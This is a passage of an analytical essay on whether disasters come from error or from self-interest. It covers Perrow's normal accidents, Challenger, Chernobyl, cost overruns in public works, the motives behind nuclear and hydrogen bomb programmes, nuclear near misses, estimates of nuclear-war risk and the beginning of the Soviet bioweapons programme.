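The best case for error comes from Charles Perrow, who developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999; first published in 1984) describes systems by two properties, complex interaction and tight coupling. When interactions are complex, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see or understand at the time. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, a breakdown at one station stops the next and everyone can see why. Tightly coupled processes run fast and cannot wait, their steps must follow a fixed order, and there is little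 spare time, equipment or staff. If something goes wrong, the operators usually have only the backups that designers planned in advance. In a loosely coupled system, they can delay, improvise or do the job another way.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear interaction | Assembly lines, post offices | Dams, power grids, railways |
| Complex interaction | Universities, mines | Nuclear and chemical plants, space missions, military early warning |

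Perrow thought the danger greatest in systems that both produce surprises and fail quickly, because small failures combine in ways that nobody can work out before the damage spreads. A university produces plenty of surprises but has time to recover from them, while a dam can fail quickly but in ways engineers understand.

Perrow's clearest example of complex interaction is the oil tanker Dauntless Colocotronis. Sailing up the Mississippi near New Orleans, it grazed a sunken wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place. The wreck made a gash just where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat, and leaked along a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated into an explosive gas that a spark ignited. The crew sprayed water on the fire, which spread the oil. A trained fire crew later opened a door but shut it again after a series of explosions. They thought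 the oil was still producing gas, so they gave up on that part of the ship. The explosions had actually come from three empty gas tanks stored behind the door, which had burst in the heat. Perrow comments that a rule against storing them there would hardly have made the ship safer, since nobody could know where the next fire would start.

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close, and the operators had no way of knowing whether it had. Other readings suggested that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Perrow argues that what the operators should have done is clear in hindsight, but that they could not have known it during the accident.

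Perrow called such accidents "normal" even though they may be rare, just as death is normal although each of us dies only once. He doubted that more safety equipment would prevent them. He cited E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who argued that backup components were the main defence against failure and also a main source of it, because each one makes the system more complex. Better organisation might not help either. Operators need the freedom to ignore the manual when they don't understand what is going wrong, but a tightly coupled system requires them to follow orders at once, and Perrow could not find a way to have both.

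Perrow did not claim that all disasters, or even most, are normal accidents. One of his other cases is the Torrey Canyon, a tanker whose captain took a shortcut through the Scilly Isles because missing the tide at his destination would have meant a five-day wait. The ship hit rocks and spilled 100,000 tons of oil. Perrow lists several small mistakes, including a steering control left on automatic, but says that pressure to deliver clearly played a part. In the 1999 edition he added that he should have said more about organisations serving as tools for the people who run them.

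### Organisations that rarely fail

Other researchers replied that some organisations, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, run hazardous systems for years with hardly any serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. According to *Taming Prometheus*, Silbey's (2009) review of research on safety and culture, early versions of their theory attributed reliability to an overriding focus on safety, protection from outside pressure and a refusal to learn by trial and error, since one error could be fatal. Later versions valued learning from failures, outside influences such as regulation, and the pursuit of other goals alongside safety. Silbey objects that when an organisation with the right features had an accident, the theorists either blamed poor management or changed the criteria for success.

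Few studies have tested the theory, and their results are mixed. One comparison that Silbey cites found that people at different levels of highly reliable organisations held much the same norms, which was unusual in other organisations. But the norms differed from one highly reliable organisation to another, and a study of two nuclear plants found that they pursued reliability in quite different ways. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory on the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, and found a series of near misses that rival groups had kept quiet.

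A good safety record is also weaker evidence than it looks. A plant with a one in a thousand chance of a major accident each year has about a 97% chance of running for 30 years without one. For a plant that is a hundred times safer, the chance is 99.97%. Thirty years without a major accident therefore barely help us tell the two plants apart, although the difference matters a great deal if an accident could be catastrophic. This counts against confident claims of reliability, but it also makes Perrow's theory hard to refute, because he too expects accidents to be rare.

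The two sides are closer than they seem. Perrow accepts that air traffic control became less complex and less tightly coupled through better organisation and technology. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whom Silbey also discusses, found that air traffic controllers openly discuss even minor mishaps, but that NASA, the American space agency, did not. So the risk of a normal accident depends partly on choices about how much slack to pay for, how hard to push for output and how to treat people who bring bad news, and these choices affect people's interests.

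### Challenger and the meaning of "acceptable"

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its two booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. NASA had seen O-ring damage on earlier flights. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added heat-resistant putty as a further seal, and because the shuttle kept coming back safely, NASA began to treat the problem as an acceptable risk.

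The forecast for Challenger's launch was exceptionally cold, and cold stiffens the rubber that sealed the joints in its boosters. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, and the shuttle took off at 36°F (2°C).

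The engineers could not prove their case that night. In Vice's *how mistakes were made*, Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's O-ring expert, recalls that NASA asked him to put numbers on his concern and he couldn't, though he knew that a cold launch would be a move "away from goodness". The data designer Edward Tufte later argued that the engineers' charts did not make the danger clear. The figures existed, however. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found O-ring damage on four of the 21 earlier launches at 61°F or above and on all three colder ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the three coldest launches would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been under 2%. A single chart of all 24 launches would have made the link between cold and damage hard to dispute.

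The commission concluded that NASA's decision-making was flawed. It said that budget cuts had forced NASA to run like a business, and that managers were under extraordinary pressure to keep to the schedule. It also said that managers had kept the teleconference dispute from their superiors and had broken rules on this and earlier occasions. Most people took this to mean that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives.

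Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes choosing the Challenger disaster as an example of wrongdoing by organisations. Her theory was that competition and scarcity push organisations to break rules, that their structure gives them opportunities, and that regulators fail to stop them. In the 13th month of the project, she examined the three most controversial alleged rule violations and found that all three actions had followed NASA's rules. She abandoned her hypothesis and reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using over 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators.

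She concluded that the disaster was a mistake, not misconduct, and called its cause the normalisation of deviance. When a rocket came back with damage that the design did not allow for, engineers studied it, found reasons to think it tolerable and recorded their conclusion. The next flight returned safely, which seemed to confirm that conclusion. Somewhat worse damage then seemed only slightly different from what everyone had already accepted, so it became normal too. No single decision looked reckless to the people making it. By January 1986, anyone who objected was challenging a long series of official judgements, and needed better evidence than a sense that cold was bad.

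Perrow disagreed, arguing in the afterword to his 1999 edition that Vaughan had ignored evidence of waste and corruption at NASA and played down accounts critical of the managers. Engineers had pounded tables and raised their voices that night, and were told to take off their engineering hats and put on their managerial ones. Perrow thought this was the use of organisational power, not culture or routine, and wrote that "we miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power."

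The record supports Vaughan on the years before the launch. Most of her evidence for that period comes from documents that engineers and managers wrote before there was a disaster to excuse. They did not expect a sociologist to read these documents, so if they had been hiding a known danger, the documents would probably contain more signs of it. The interviews deserve less weight because they took place after the accident, when the people interviewed had good reason to make their actions sound routine.

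Perrow has the better argument about the teleconference. The engineers who knew the joint best did not treat the risk as normal that night, and a culture that both sides shared cannot explain why one side won. NASA was the customer, and Thiokol's managers had the authority to overrule their staff. Vaughan could reply that the culture shaped what counted as a good argument, which would explain why the managers found the objection weak. That is plausible, but the managers also asked for proof that it was unsafe to fly rather than proof that it was safe, which favoured the schedule.

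Perrow used "power" to mean the ability to override other people, which is different from the desire for power. The managers who used that ability gained no new control over anyone by launching. They wanted to keep to a timetable and, in Thiokol's case, presumably to please a customer. They cannot have expected an explosion, because losing the crew was far worse for their interests than any delay. The most likely explanation is that their interests made them too ready to believe that the joint would hold. The crew would have lived if the joint had been sound or if the managers had waited for warmer weather, so the faulty joint and the decision to launch both pass the but-for test.

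In 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return after a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and NASA had again come to regard the problem as tolerable. The accident board described the same process of normalisation, but Vaughan worked on its report, so the two accounts are not independent. Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, note that the board also linked the accident to budgets and policy after the Cold War. A second such accident after 17 years counts against blaming a few bad managers, and suggests that the pressures on the agency outlasted the people who gave way to them in 1986.

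### Chernobyl and the blaming of operators

The Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 began with a safety test. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, engineers wanted to know whether a turbine slowing down after a power cut could still produce enough electricity to drive the reactor's main water pumps. They planned to run the reactor at about 30% of full power. Instead the power fell almost to zero, and the operators raised it to only about 6% by withdrawing most of the control rods. They had also switched off some safety systems. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged to an estimated 100 times its normal maximum, and the reactor exploded within seconds.

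The first international explanation of the Chernobyl accident was the *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), published it after a meeting in Vienna that August. Soviet experts helped to prepare it, and their own paper, the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986), drew on a Soviet government commission's conclusions. INSAG therefore had to rely on what the state that had built the reactor chose to tell it. INSAG-1 put most of the blame on the operators, who had apparently broken a series of rules.

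In 1991 a Soviet commission reassessed the causes, and INSAG revised its account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, which placed much more weight on two faults in the reactor's design. In this type of reactor, the cooling water also absorbs neutrons, the particles that keep the nuclear reaction going. When water turned to steam it absorbed fewer of them, so the reaction sped up and produced more steam. The control rods, which had graphite sections at their lower ends, made this worse. When operators inserted fully withdrawn rods, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor, so the emergency shutdown increased the power there for a few seconds. The European Nuclear Society says the design was prone to power surges, had no full containment building, and could not have obtained a licence outside the Soviet Union.

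The designers had known about the rods since 1983, when engineers noticed the effect while starting up a similar reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. They told other plants that they would change the design, but by 1986 they had not changed it at Chernobyl, and the operating instructions did not explain the danger. INSAG also found that some of the operators' supposed violations had not broken any rule in force at the time. Vaughan found that the first investigators at NASA had made the same mistake of judging people by rules they did not have at the time.

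INSAG-7 did not clear the operators. According to the IAEA, INSAG stood by the general conclusions of its first report. It described a poor attitude to safety at the plant and throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated reactors. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test, thought this still left too much blame on the staff. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995), he disputed technical points such as the claim that high coolant flow had made the water start boiling at the bottom of the reactor. He had served three years of a ten-year prison sentence for his part in the accident, so he had an obvious interest in the answer, but that does not make his technical objections wrong.

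Given what the designers knew, it is hard to blame Chernobyl on the operators alone, but the designers' motives are less clear. Many of them seem to have thought that the conditions in which the rods would be dangerous would never arise, an ordinary engineering misjudgement not very different from NASA's belief in its O-rings. Their failure to warn the operators clearly is harder to explain innocently, as is the emphasis on the operators' behaviour in the Soviet account of 1986. A court imprisoned Dyatlov and other plant officials but none of the designers. Dekker and Nyce report that Valery Legasov, who led the Soviet delegation in Vienna, came to see the accident as the culmination of how the country had run its economy for decades. His view points to a system of targets and secrecy more than to anyone's ambition.

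Perrow had described this kind of blame before Chernobyl. Dekker and Nyce quote his observation that official inquiries usually begin by assuming that the operator failed, and stop if they can show it. If investigators find a faulty design, the owners must pay for shutdowns and alterations. Finding bad management threatens the people in charge, but if investigators blame operators, they only need to recommend better training. After two Boeing 737 crashes, for instance, the manufacturer's representatives insisted that the pilots had pressed the wrong rudder pedal. The fault turned out to be in a part that controlled the rudder, and after an expensive repair this sort of crash never happened again.

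Perrow found that he too had trusted biased sources. His student Leo Tasca compared official American reports on four ship collisions with the evidence in later lawsuits. In all four, the official report left out or neglected the facts that would make the shipowners liable, and the courts made the owners pay.

A count of causes taken from official reports will overstate operator error. A closer look often traces the accident to another mistake further up, such as a badly designed control rod or rudder part. People at the top can protect their interests after an accident they did not cause, but if they do so by hiding a fault, they may cause the next one, and then the cover-up matters as much as the original error.

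### A statistical test of error against deceit

It is rarely clear from a single disaster whether people were mistaken or self-interested, because both usually leave the same evidence. The two are easier to tell apart when people make the same kind of forecast many times. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2002) compares forecast and actual building costs, adjusted for inflation, for 258 transport projects worth about $90 billion, completed in 20 countries between 1927 and 1998. Each forecast was the one available when the authorities decided to build.

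They reasoned that honest mistakes would make about as many forecasts too high as too low, and that the errors would shrink as forecasters gained experience and better methods. The data showed neither pattern. Actual costs exceeded the forecast in 86% of projects and were 28% higher on average across the whole sample. The underestimates were also larger than the overestimates, and the probability of either imbalance arising by chance was below one in a thousand.

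| Type of project | Number | Average excess over forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% |

Forecasters also showed no sign of learning, and their forecasts were about as wrong in the 1990s as they had been 70 years before. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors found no significant link between the size of the error and the year of the decision to build in the 111 projects for which they had that year, or between error and year of completion in 246 projects.

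They therefore rejected technical explanations such as poor data and honest mistakes. They also rejected optimism as the main cause, because they doubted that a whole profession could go on deceiving itself for 70 years. They concluded that the best explanation was lying by people who wanted to start projects and profit from them. They cited Martin Wachs, who had interviewed American transport planners. Planner after planner told him they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered a project's estimated cost and raised its expected passenger numbers because a local politician wanted it to go ahead.

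They did not claim to have proved this, and wrote that final proof would require asking many forecasters about their intentions, as Wachs had done with a few. They also admitted that their sample was not random, since they could use only projects with available data, though they thought this made the overruns look smaller than they were.

The test is less decisive than it looks, because honest errors can also fall more often on one side. Building costs can double or triple but cannot fall below zero, so a forecaster who names the most likely cost will usually be too low. This effect is probably too small to explain underestimates in 86% of projects. If costs follow a lognormal curve, a common model for quantities with a long upper tail, such forecasts would be too low in about 66% of projects when the average overrun is 28%.

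The way governments choose projects could account for the rest. Suppose a government is choosing among three equally valuable projects that will each cost 100. Honest forecasters estimate each cost, and their estimates follow a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 20. The government builds the project with the lowest forecast. That forecast will be too high only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. So 87.5% of the projects it builds this way will cost more than forecast, and the average project will cost about a quarter more, though nobody has lied. These invented numbers give almost the same result as the real data. The pattern would last as long as forecasts stayed equally imprecise.

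The figures are therefore consistent with both lying and a system that picks the most optimistic of several honest forecasts, though Wachs's interviews are direct evidence that some planners were dishonest. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors suspected that roads had smaller overruns because governments often fund them by formula, without a contest that would reward a low estimate. Selection from honest forecasts would produce the same difference. Either way, experienced officials should have noticed that the winning forecast is usually too low and added a margin. If they knew and did nothing, that looks more like self-interest than error. Yet a planner who adds an honest margin will lose to one who does not, so competition might keep forecasts low even if most planners would rather tell the truth.

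Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in 2018 that the data did not support the charge of deceit. They also objected to measuring overruns from the decision to build, since projects often change afterwards. A railway may gain better crossings and new fences, for example, that were not in the original estimate. Flyvbjerg and twelve co-authors replied in 2019 with *On De-bunking 'Fake News' in the Post-Truth Era*, which defended their methods and accused the critics of statistical errors.

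Flyvbjerg and colleagues had already answered the point about the starting date in the original paper. To judge whether decision-makers had good information, the relevant forecast is the one they had when they decided. The researchers added that promoters often leave out safety and environmental costs on purpose and bring them in later. The first reply is sound, but it justifies only the measurement. The second assumes the deceit the data are supposed to show, so it needs support from interviews or documents. Flyvbjerg's later work gives more weight to honest optimism alongside deliberate misrepresentation, which seems to fit the evidence better than lying alone.

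People who promote a dangerous machine also forecast its safety, and some well-known forecasts have been too optimistic. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 times and NASA lost two, or about 1 in 68. The managers had more to gain from a low figure, and their error was about a thousand times larger than the engineers'. Such cases may not be typical, though, because we mostly hear about a safety forecast after an accident. If a forecast is too pessimistic, the project may never go ahead, and nobody finds out that the forecast was wrong.

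## Why were nuclear and biological weapons built, and what part have accidents played?

The desire for power explains much of the history of nuclear and biological weapons. It ought to explain them more easily than it explains the space shuttle and Chernobyl accidents, because the weapons' makers wanted to be able to kill on a huge scale, while the people who operated the shuttle and the reactor wanted to run them safely. But the first atomic bomb project began mostly out of fear, and the motives changed as the work went on.

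### From a German bomb to a Japanese target

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists soon realised that it might make an extremely powerful bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build one. Several of the scientists who pushed hardest for an Allied bomb were refugees from Hitler. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, moved to Liverpool in the spring of 1939 and had to leave his sick wife in Warsaw days before Germany invaded.

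Miller's (2005) blog post *leaving manhatten project* quotes the explanation Rotblat published forty years after the war. Rotblat had convinced himself that the only way to stop Germany from using an atomic bomb was for the Allies to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never thought they should use it, even against Germany. He wanted safety, and his reasoning rested on a mistaken estimate of the enemy. By 1942 the German army had given up hope of building a bomb in time for the war, but the Allies had no good evidence of this until late 1944.

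Some American officials had other aims well before then. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls a remark General Leslie Groves made one evening in March 1944 at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Groves, who ran the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, said the real purpose of the bomb was, of course, to subdue the Soviets. They were American allies at the time, and thousands of them were dying every day on the Eastern Front. Rotblat did not claim to remember the exact words, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge in 1942. He may have exaggerated, because it helped to sound tough on communism at that hearing. The committee overseeing the project had also discussed a first target as early as May 1943, and it favoured the Japanese fleet.

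Once Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He had talked to many of the scientists who stayed, and the reason they gave most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He wrote that all of these scientists were a minority with a social conscience, and that most were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

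Rotblat's account of his departure should be read with some caution. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025), by his biographer Brown, calls the circumstances "far more complicated than the moralistic account" of 1985, though no less noble. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that some of his papers are inconsistent with what he wrote. Rotblat admitted that the official reason for his leaving was false. Intelligence officers had accused him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets, and though their file did not hold up, they insisted that he keep quiet about his real reason. He and his superior, James Chadwick, agreed to say that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife. Rotblat had also hesitated to leave. In a statement quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he says he saw from the beginning that his reason for joining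 no longer really justified his being there, but he stayed in case the Germans found a short cut.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, described the pull of curiosity at the 1954 hearing that led to the loss of his security clearance. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he testified. He added that people argue about what to do with an invention only after it works, and that this was how it had been with the atomic bomb. Such curiosity is neither a desire for power nor a technical error. Curiosity alone could not have paid for the factories that made the bomb's fuel, but it helped keep the scientists at work after the reason many of them had given for starting was gone.

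### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, years before most Americans expected. Some scientists and officials then called for an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as the atomic bombs of the day. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear work, asked its scientific advisers for their opinion.

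The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously declined to endorse the plan for a hydrogen bomb. Its members were not sure the bomb would work, but they thought an imaginative effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. They saw no upper limit to its power. Six of them wrote that the United States should never make one, because it might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite all nations to pledge not to build it. They thought instruments would very probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, even without inspections. Both groups argued that the United States could already retaliate with its atomic bombs.

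Supporters of the hydrogen bomb mostly talked about the Soviet Union getting it first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called that prospect "intolerable" and said that American restraint would not stop anyone else. The physicist Luis Alvarez testified in 1954 that his overpowering reason had been the fear of waking up to pictures of a Soviet explosion, according to Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Lewis Strauss (1949), one of the five atomic energy commissioners, wrote that a "government of atheists" would hardly give up the weapon on moral grounds. He also wrote that the danger lay in human behaviour and not in the weapon's physical nature. Writers who blame ambition for dangerous technology would agree with that, though Strauss was arguing for building the bomb.

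Besides fearing a Soviet hydrogen bomb, the Joint Chiefs valued the weapon for offense, because it would give them more choices in a war. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council paper that became the basis of American Cold War strategy, gives both motives. It argues that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, it could put much more pressure on the free world, and that if the United States got it first, it should for a time be able to put more pressure on the Soviet Union. The second motive is a desire for power under any definition. The council wrote the paper a few months after Truman's decision, so it shows how officials thought but not what persuaded him.

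Truman decided to develop the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. Coffey, in *Building the hydrogen bomb*, thinks he had made up his mind beforehand, without considering the technical problems or the strategy, because he needed to look tough after months of bad news, including the communist victory in China. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* recounts that Truman complained of "being blitzed" by the military, but he seems to have had little doubt about the outcome. His public announcement, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, spoke of his duty to make sure the country could defend itself "against any possible aggressor" and said only that he had told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue its work. The New York Review of Books notes that a secret order in March called for an all-out effort. Defence, party politics and national status all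 favoured the same choice, so the choice does not show which of them moved him.

It is also unclear whether American restraint would have made any difference. Coffey thinks not, since the Soviet Union was working hard on its own hydrogen bomb and would have succeeded eventually. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design it, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have gone ahead either way. But Herbert York, a physicist who later directed an American weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers were basically right and the United States could safely have waited. He reasoned that if the Soviets had tested first, the Americans could have caught up before the gap mattered, and would have had large atomic bombs in the meantime. Sakharov and York can both be right, since Stalin's ambitions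 may have made a Soviet hydrogen bomb nearly certain, while American fear still made the race faster than it had to be.

A new design in 1951 made success look likely, and most of the advisers' resistance ended. Oppenheimer used the phrase "technically sweet" to explain this change. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952 and another, Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in March 1954. Bravo exploded with about two and a half times the power its designers had predicted, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone. One of the boat's crew died that September. The designers had made a serious technical error, but it could do so much harm only because governments had deliberately created the weapons programme.

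### Why other countries wanted the bomb

In the 1996 article *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, political scientist Scott Sagan offered three models. In the security model, a state wants the bomb because a rival has one or threatens the state in some other way. In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves people inside the state, such as scientists who want funding, officers who want new forces and politicians who want votes. In the norms model, leaders want the bomb as a symbol, usually of modernity and great-power rank. The norms model is the closest of the three to the view that ambition drives the danger, because it explains the bomb as a way to gain status.

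Pakistan fits the security model well, though the threat from India does not alone explain its decision to build a bomb. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, its new leader, gathered the country's scientists in January 1972 and asked them for a bomb, a few weeks after India had defeated Pakistan and helped its eastern half break away as Bangladesh. Pakistan held its first tests in May 1998, less than three weeks after India's. But Bhutto had wanted a bomb since the mid-1960s, when he was foreign minister. India was already a threat then, yet President Ayub Khan turned the idea down.

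Sagan used India to test the domestic politics model. China, which had beaten India in a border war in 1962, tested a bomb in 1964. If security had driven India's decision, it should have tested its own soon after, but it waited almost ten years. When it tested a bomb in May 1974, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi was facing strikes and a severe recession. She consulted a small circle of scientists and advisers and largely left out the defence and foreign ministries, which is odd if the purpose was military. The test was popular, at least briefly. Sagan's case is mostly about timing, though, and India's scientists would have had little to test in 1974 without years of earlier work that China's bomb had encouraged.

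France is the obvious example for the norms model. Charles de Gaulle, its president from 1959, linked the bomb to national greatness, and after the first French test in 1960 his message called France "stronger and prouder" that morning. France relied on an American promise of protection that de Gaulle doubted, but Italy relied on the same promise and had no bomb, which suggests that pride mattered. Still, de Gaulle's doubts were sincere and reasonable, since no one could be sure that an American president would risk New York for Paris.

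Jacques Hymans looked at individual leaders instead, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006). He argued that most leaders do not want the bomb even when their countries could build it, and that the exceptions combine fear of a particular enemy with pride in their nation. The fear makes the threat seem urgent, and the pride convinces them that their nation can and should face that enemy alone. Hymans calls these leaders oppositional nationalists. He identified them by analysing how leaders spoke about their own and other countries in speeches.

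India in 1998 is one of Hymans's best cases. Several prime ministers had kept the option of a bomb open for years without taking it. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, whom Hymans classes as an oppositional nationalist, took office in March and tested in May, although India's situation had hardly changed. But Vajpayee's party had called for a bomb for decades, so its policy may explain the decision as much as his emotions do. Narasimha Rao, a predecessor without the same outlook, had also prepared a test in 1995, and he seems to have stopped after American satellites spotted the preparations.

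Together, these accounts support a limited version of the claim about power. Pride and the desire for status helped lead some governments to build the bomb, usually when they also faced a real enemy. Fear was present in nearly every case, while status-seeking is also common among governments that never built one.

### Near misses

Governments built these weapons deliberately, but none wanted to fire one by mistake. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tests high-reliability theory by examining how close they came. The American armed forces should have been a good case for the theory, since they had money, discipline and every reason to prevent an accidental war, but Sagan found more support for Perrow's theory of normal accidents.

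On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the wrong alarm ring, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

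Sagan also found that safety measures could create new dangers. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed near Thule, an American base in Greenland with radar to detect Soviet missiles. The bomber was monitoring the base so that, if commanders lost contact with Thule, they could tell an attack from a broken communications line. If it had crashed onto the base, the crash would have looked much like a Soviet attack.

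The accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina, on 24 January 1961 posed a different kind of danger, an accidental nuclear explosion on American soil. A B-52 broke up in the air after a fuel leak, killing three of its eight crew, and two hydrogen bombs fell out, each over 200 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The parachute on one of them opened, and that bomb went through most of the steps that would follow a deliberate release. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at a government weapons laboratory, reviewed the accident in 1969 and concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe, and that an electrical fault during the break-up could credibly have bypassed it. Defenders of the system point out that the switch worked. Even a full explosion would have been a regional disaster, far below the threshold of a global catastrophe unless someone had mistaken it for an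 attack.

False alarms could start a war, so they matter more for global risk. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on higher alert, and fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and decided after about six minutes that there was no attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Operators at a New Jersey radar station had made a similar mistake in October 1962, when a test tape led them to report a missile heading from Cuba to Florida.

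On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Three weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were very bad. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He later said he had thought the odds that the attack was real were about even. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile launches.

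Bruno Tertrais (2017), a French defence analyst, thinks that writers exaggerate such incidents. He argues that no false alarm brought a leader close to ordering a launch and that the checks worked each time. Petrov, for example, could not have launched anything, and his superiors would have wanted other evidence. This fairly corrects the popular story that one man saved the world, but it is less reassuring about a false alarm during a crisis, when superiors would already be expecting an attack.

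### Can anyone estimate the yearly risk?

In 2008, Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, made a simple estimate of the yearly chance that a crisis like the one over Cuba would lead to full-scale nuclear war. He counted three events in 50 years that could have led to such a crisis and assumed that one in three would, which gives 0.02 crises a year. He put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in such a crisis at between 10% and 50%, and used the same range for the chance that this would escalate to full-scale war. Multiplying these gives between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. The estimate includes deliberate escalation as well as accidents.

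Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler (2013) modelled the narrower risk that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the steps needed to produce an event, to combine the rate of serious false alarms with the frequency of crises and the chance that leaders would believe the alarm. They estimated the risk at about 0.02% to 7% a year.

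The highest number in that range is 350 times the lowest, mainly because researchers have some data on how often false alarms occur but none on how often leaders respond to them with a launch, which has never happened. If the risk had been 7% a year for the last 60 years, the chance of avoiding such a war would have been only about 1%, so the top of the range looks too high for the past. That chance would have been about 55% at 1% a year and about 99% at 0.02%, so the record is little help in choosing between those two rates. The risk has probably not been constant either. It must have been much higher in October 1962 than in 1995, so averages over calm decades are a poor guide to the risk in the next crisis.

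### A secret programme and a missing filter

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Soon afterwards it greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines.

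Sagan's models for nuclear weapons help here too. A secret weapon brings no prestige abroad and cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, so the remaining motives are possible use in war and domestic interests. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), describe how leading biologists, above all Yuri Ovchinnikov, persuaded the Soviet leadership that the new molecular biology had military uses. The field had suffered badly under Stalin, and military money helped to rebuild it. Fear also played a part. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly breaking the convention as well, though there is no good evidence that they were.

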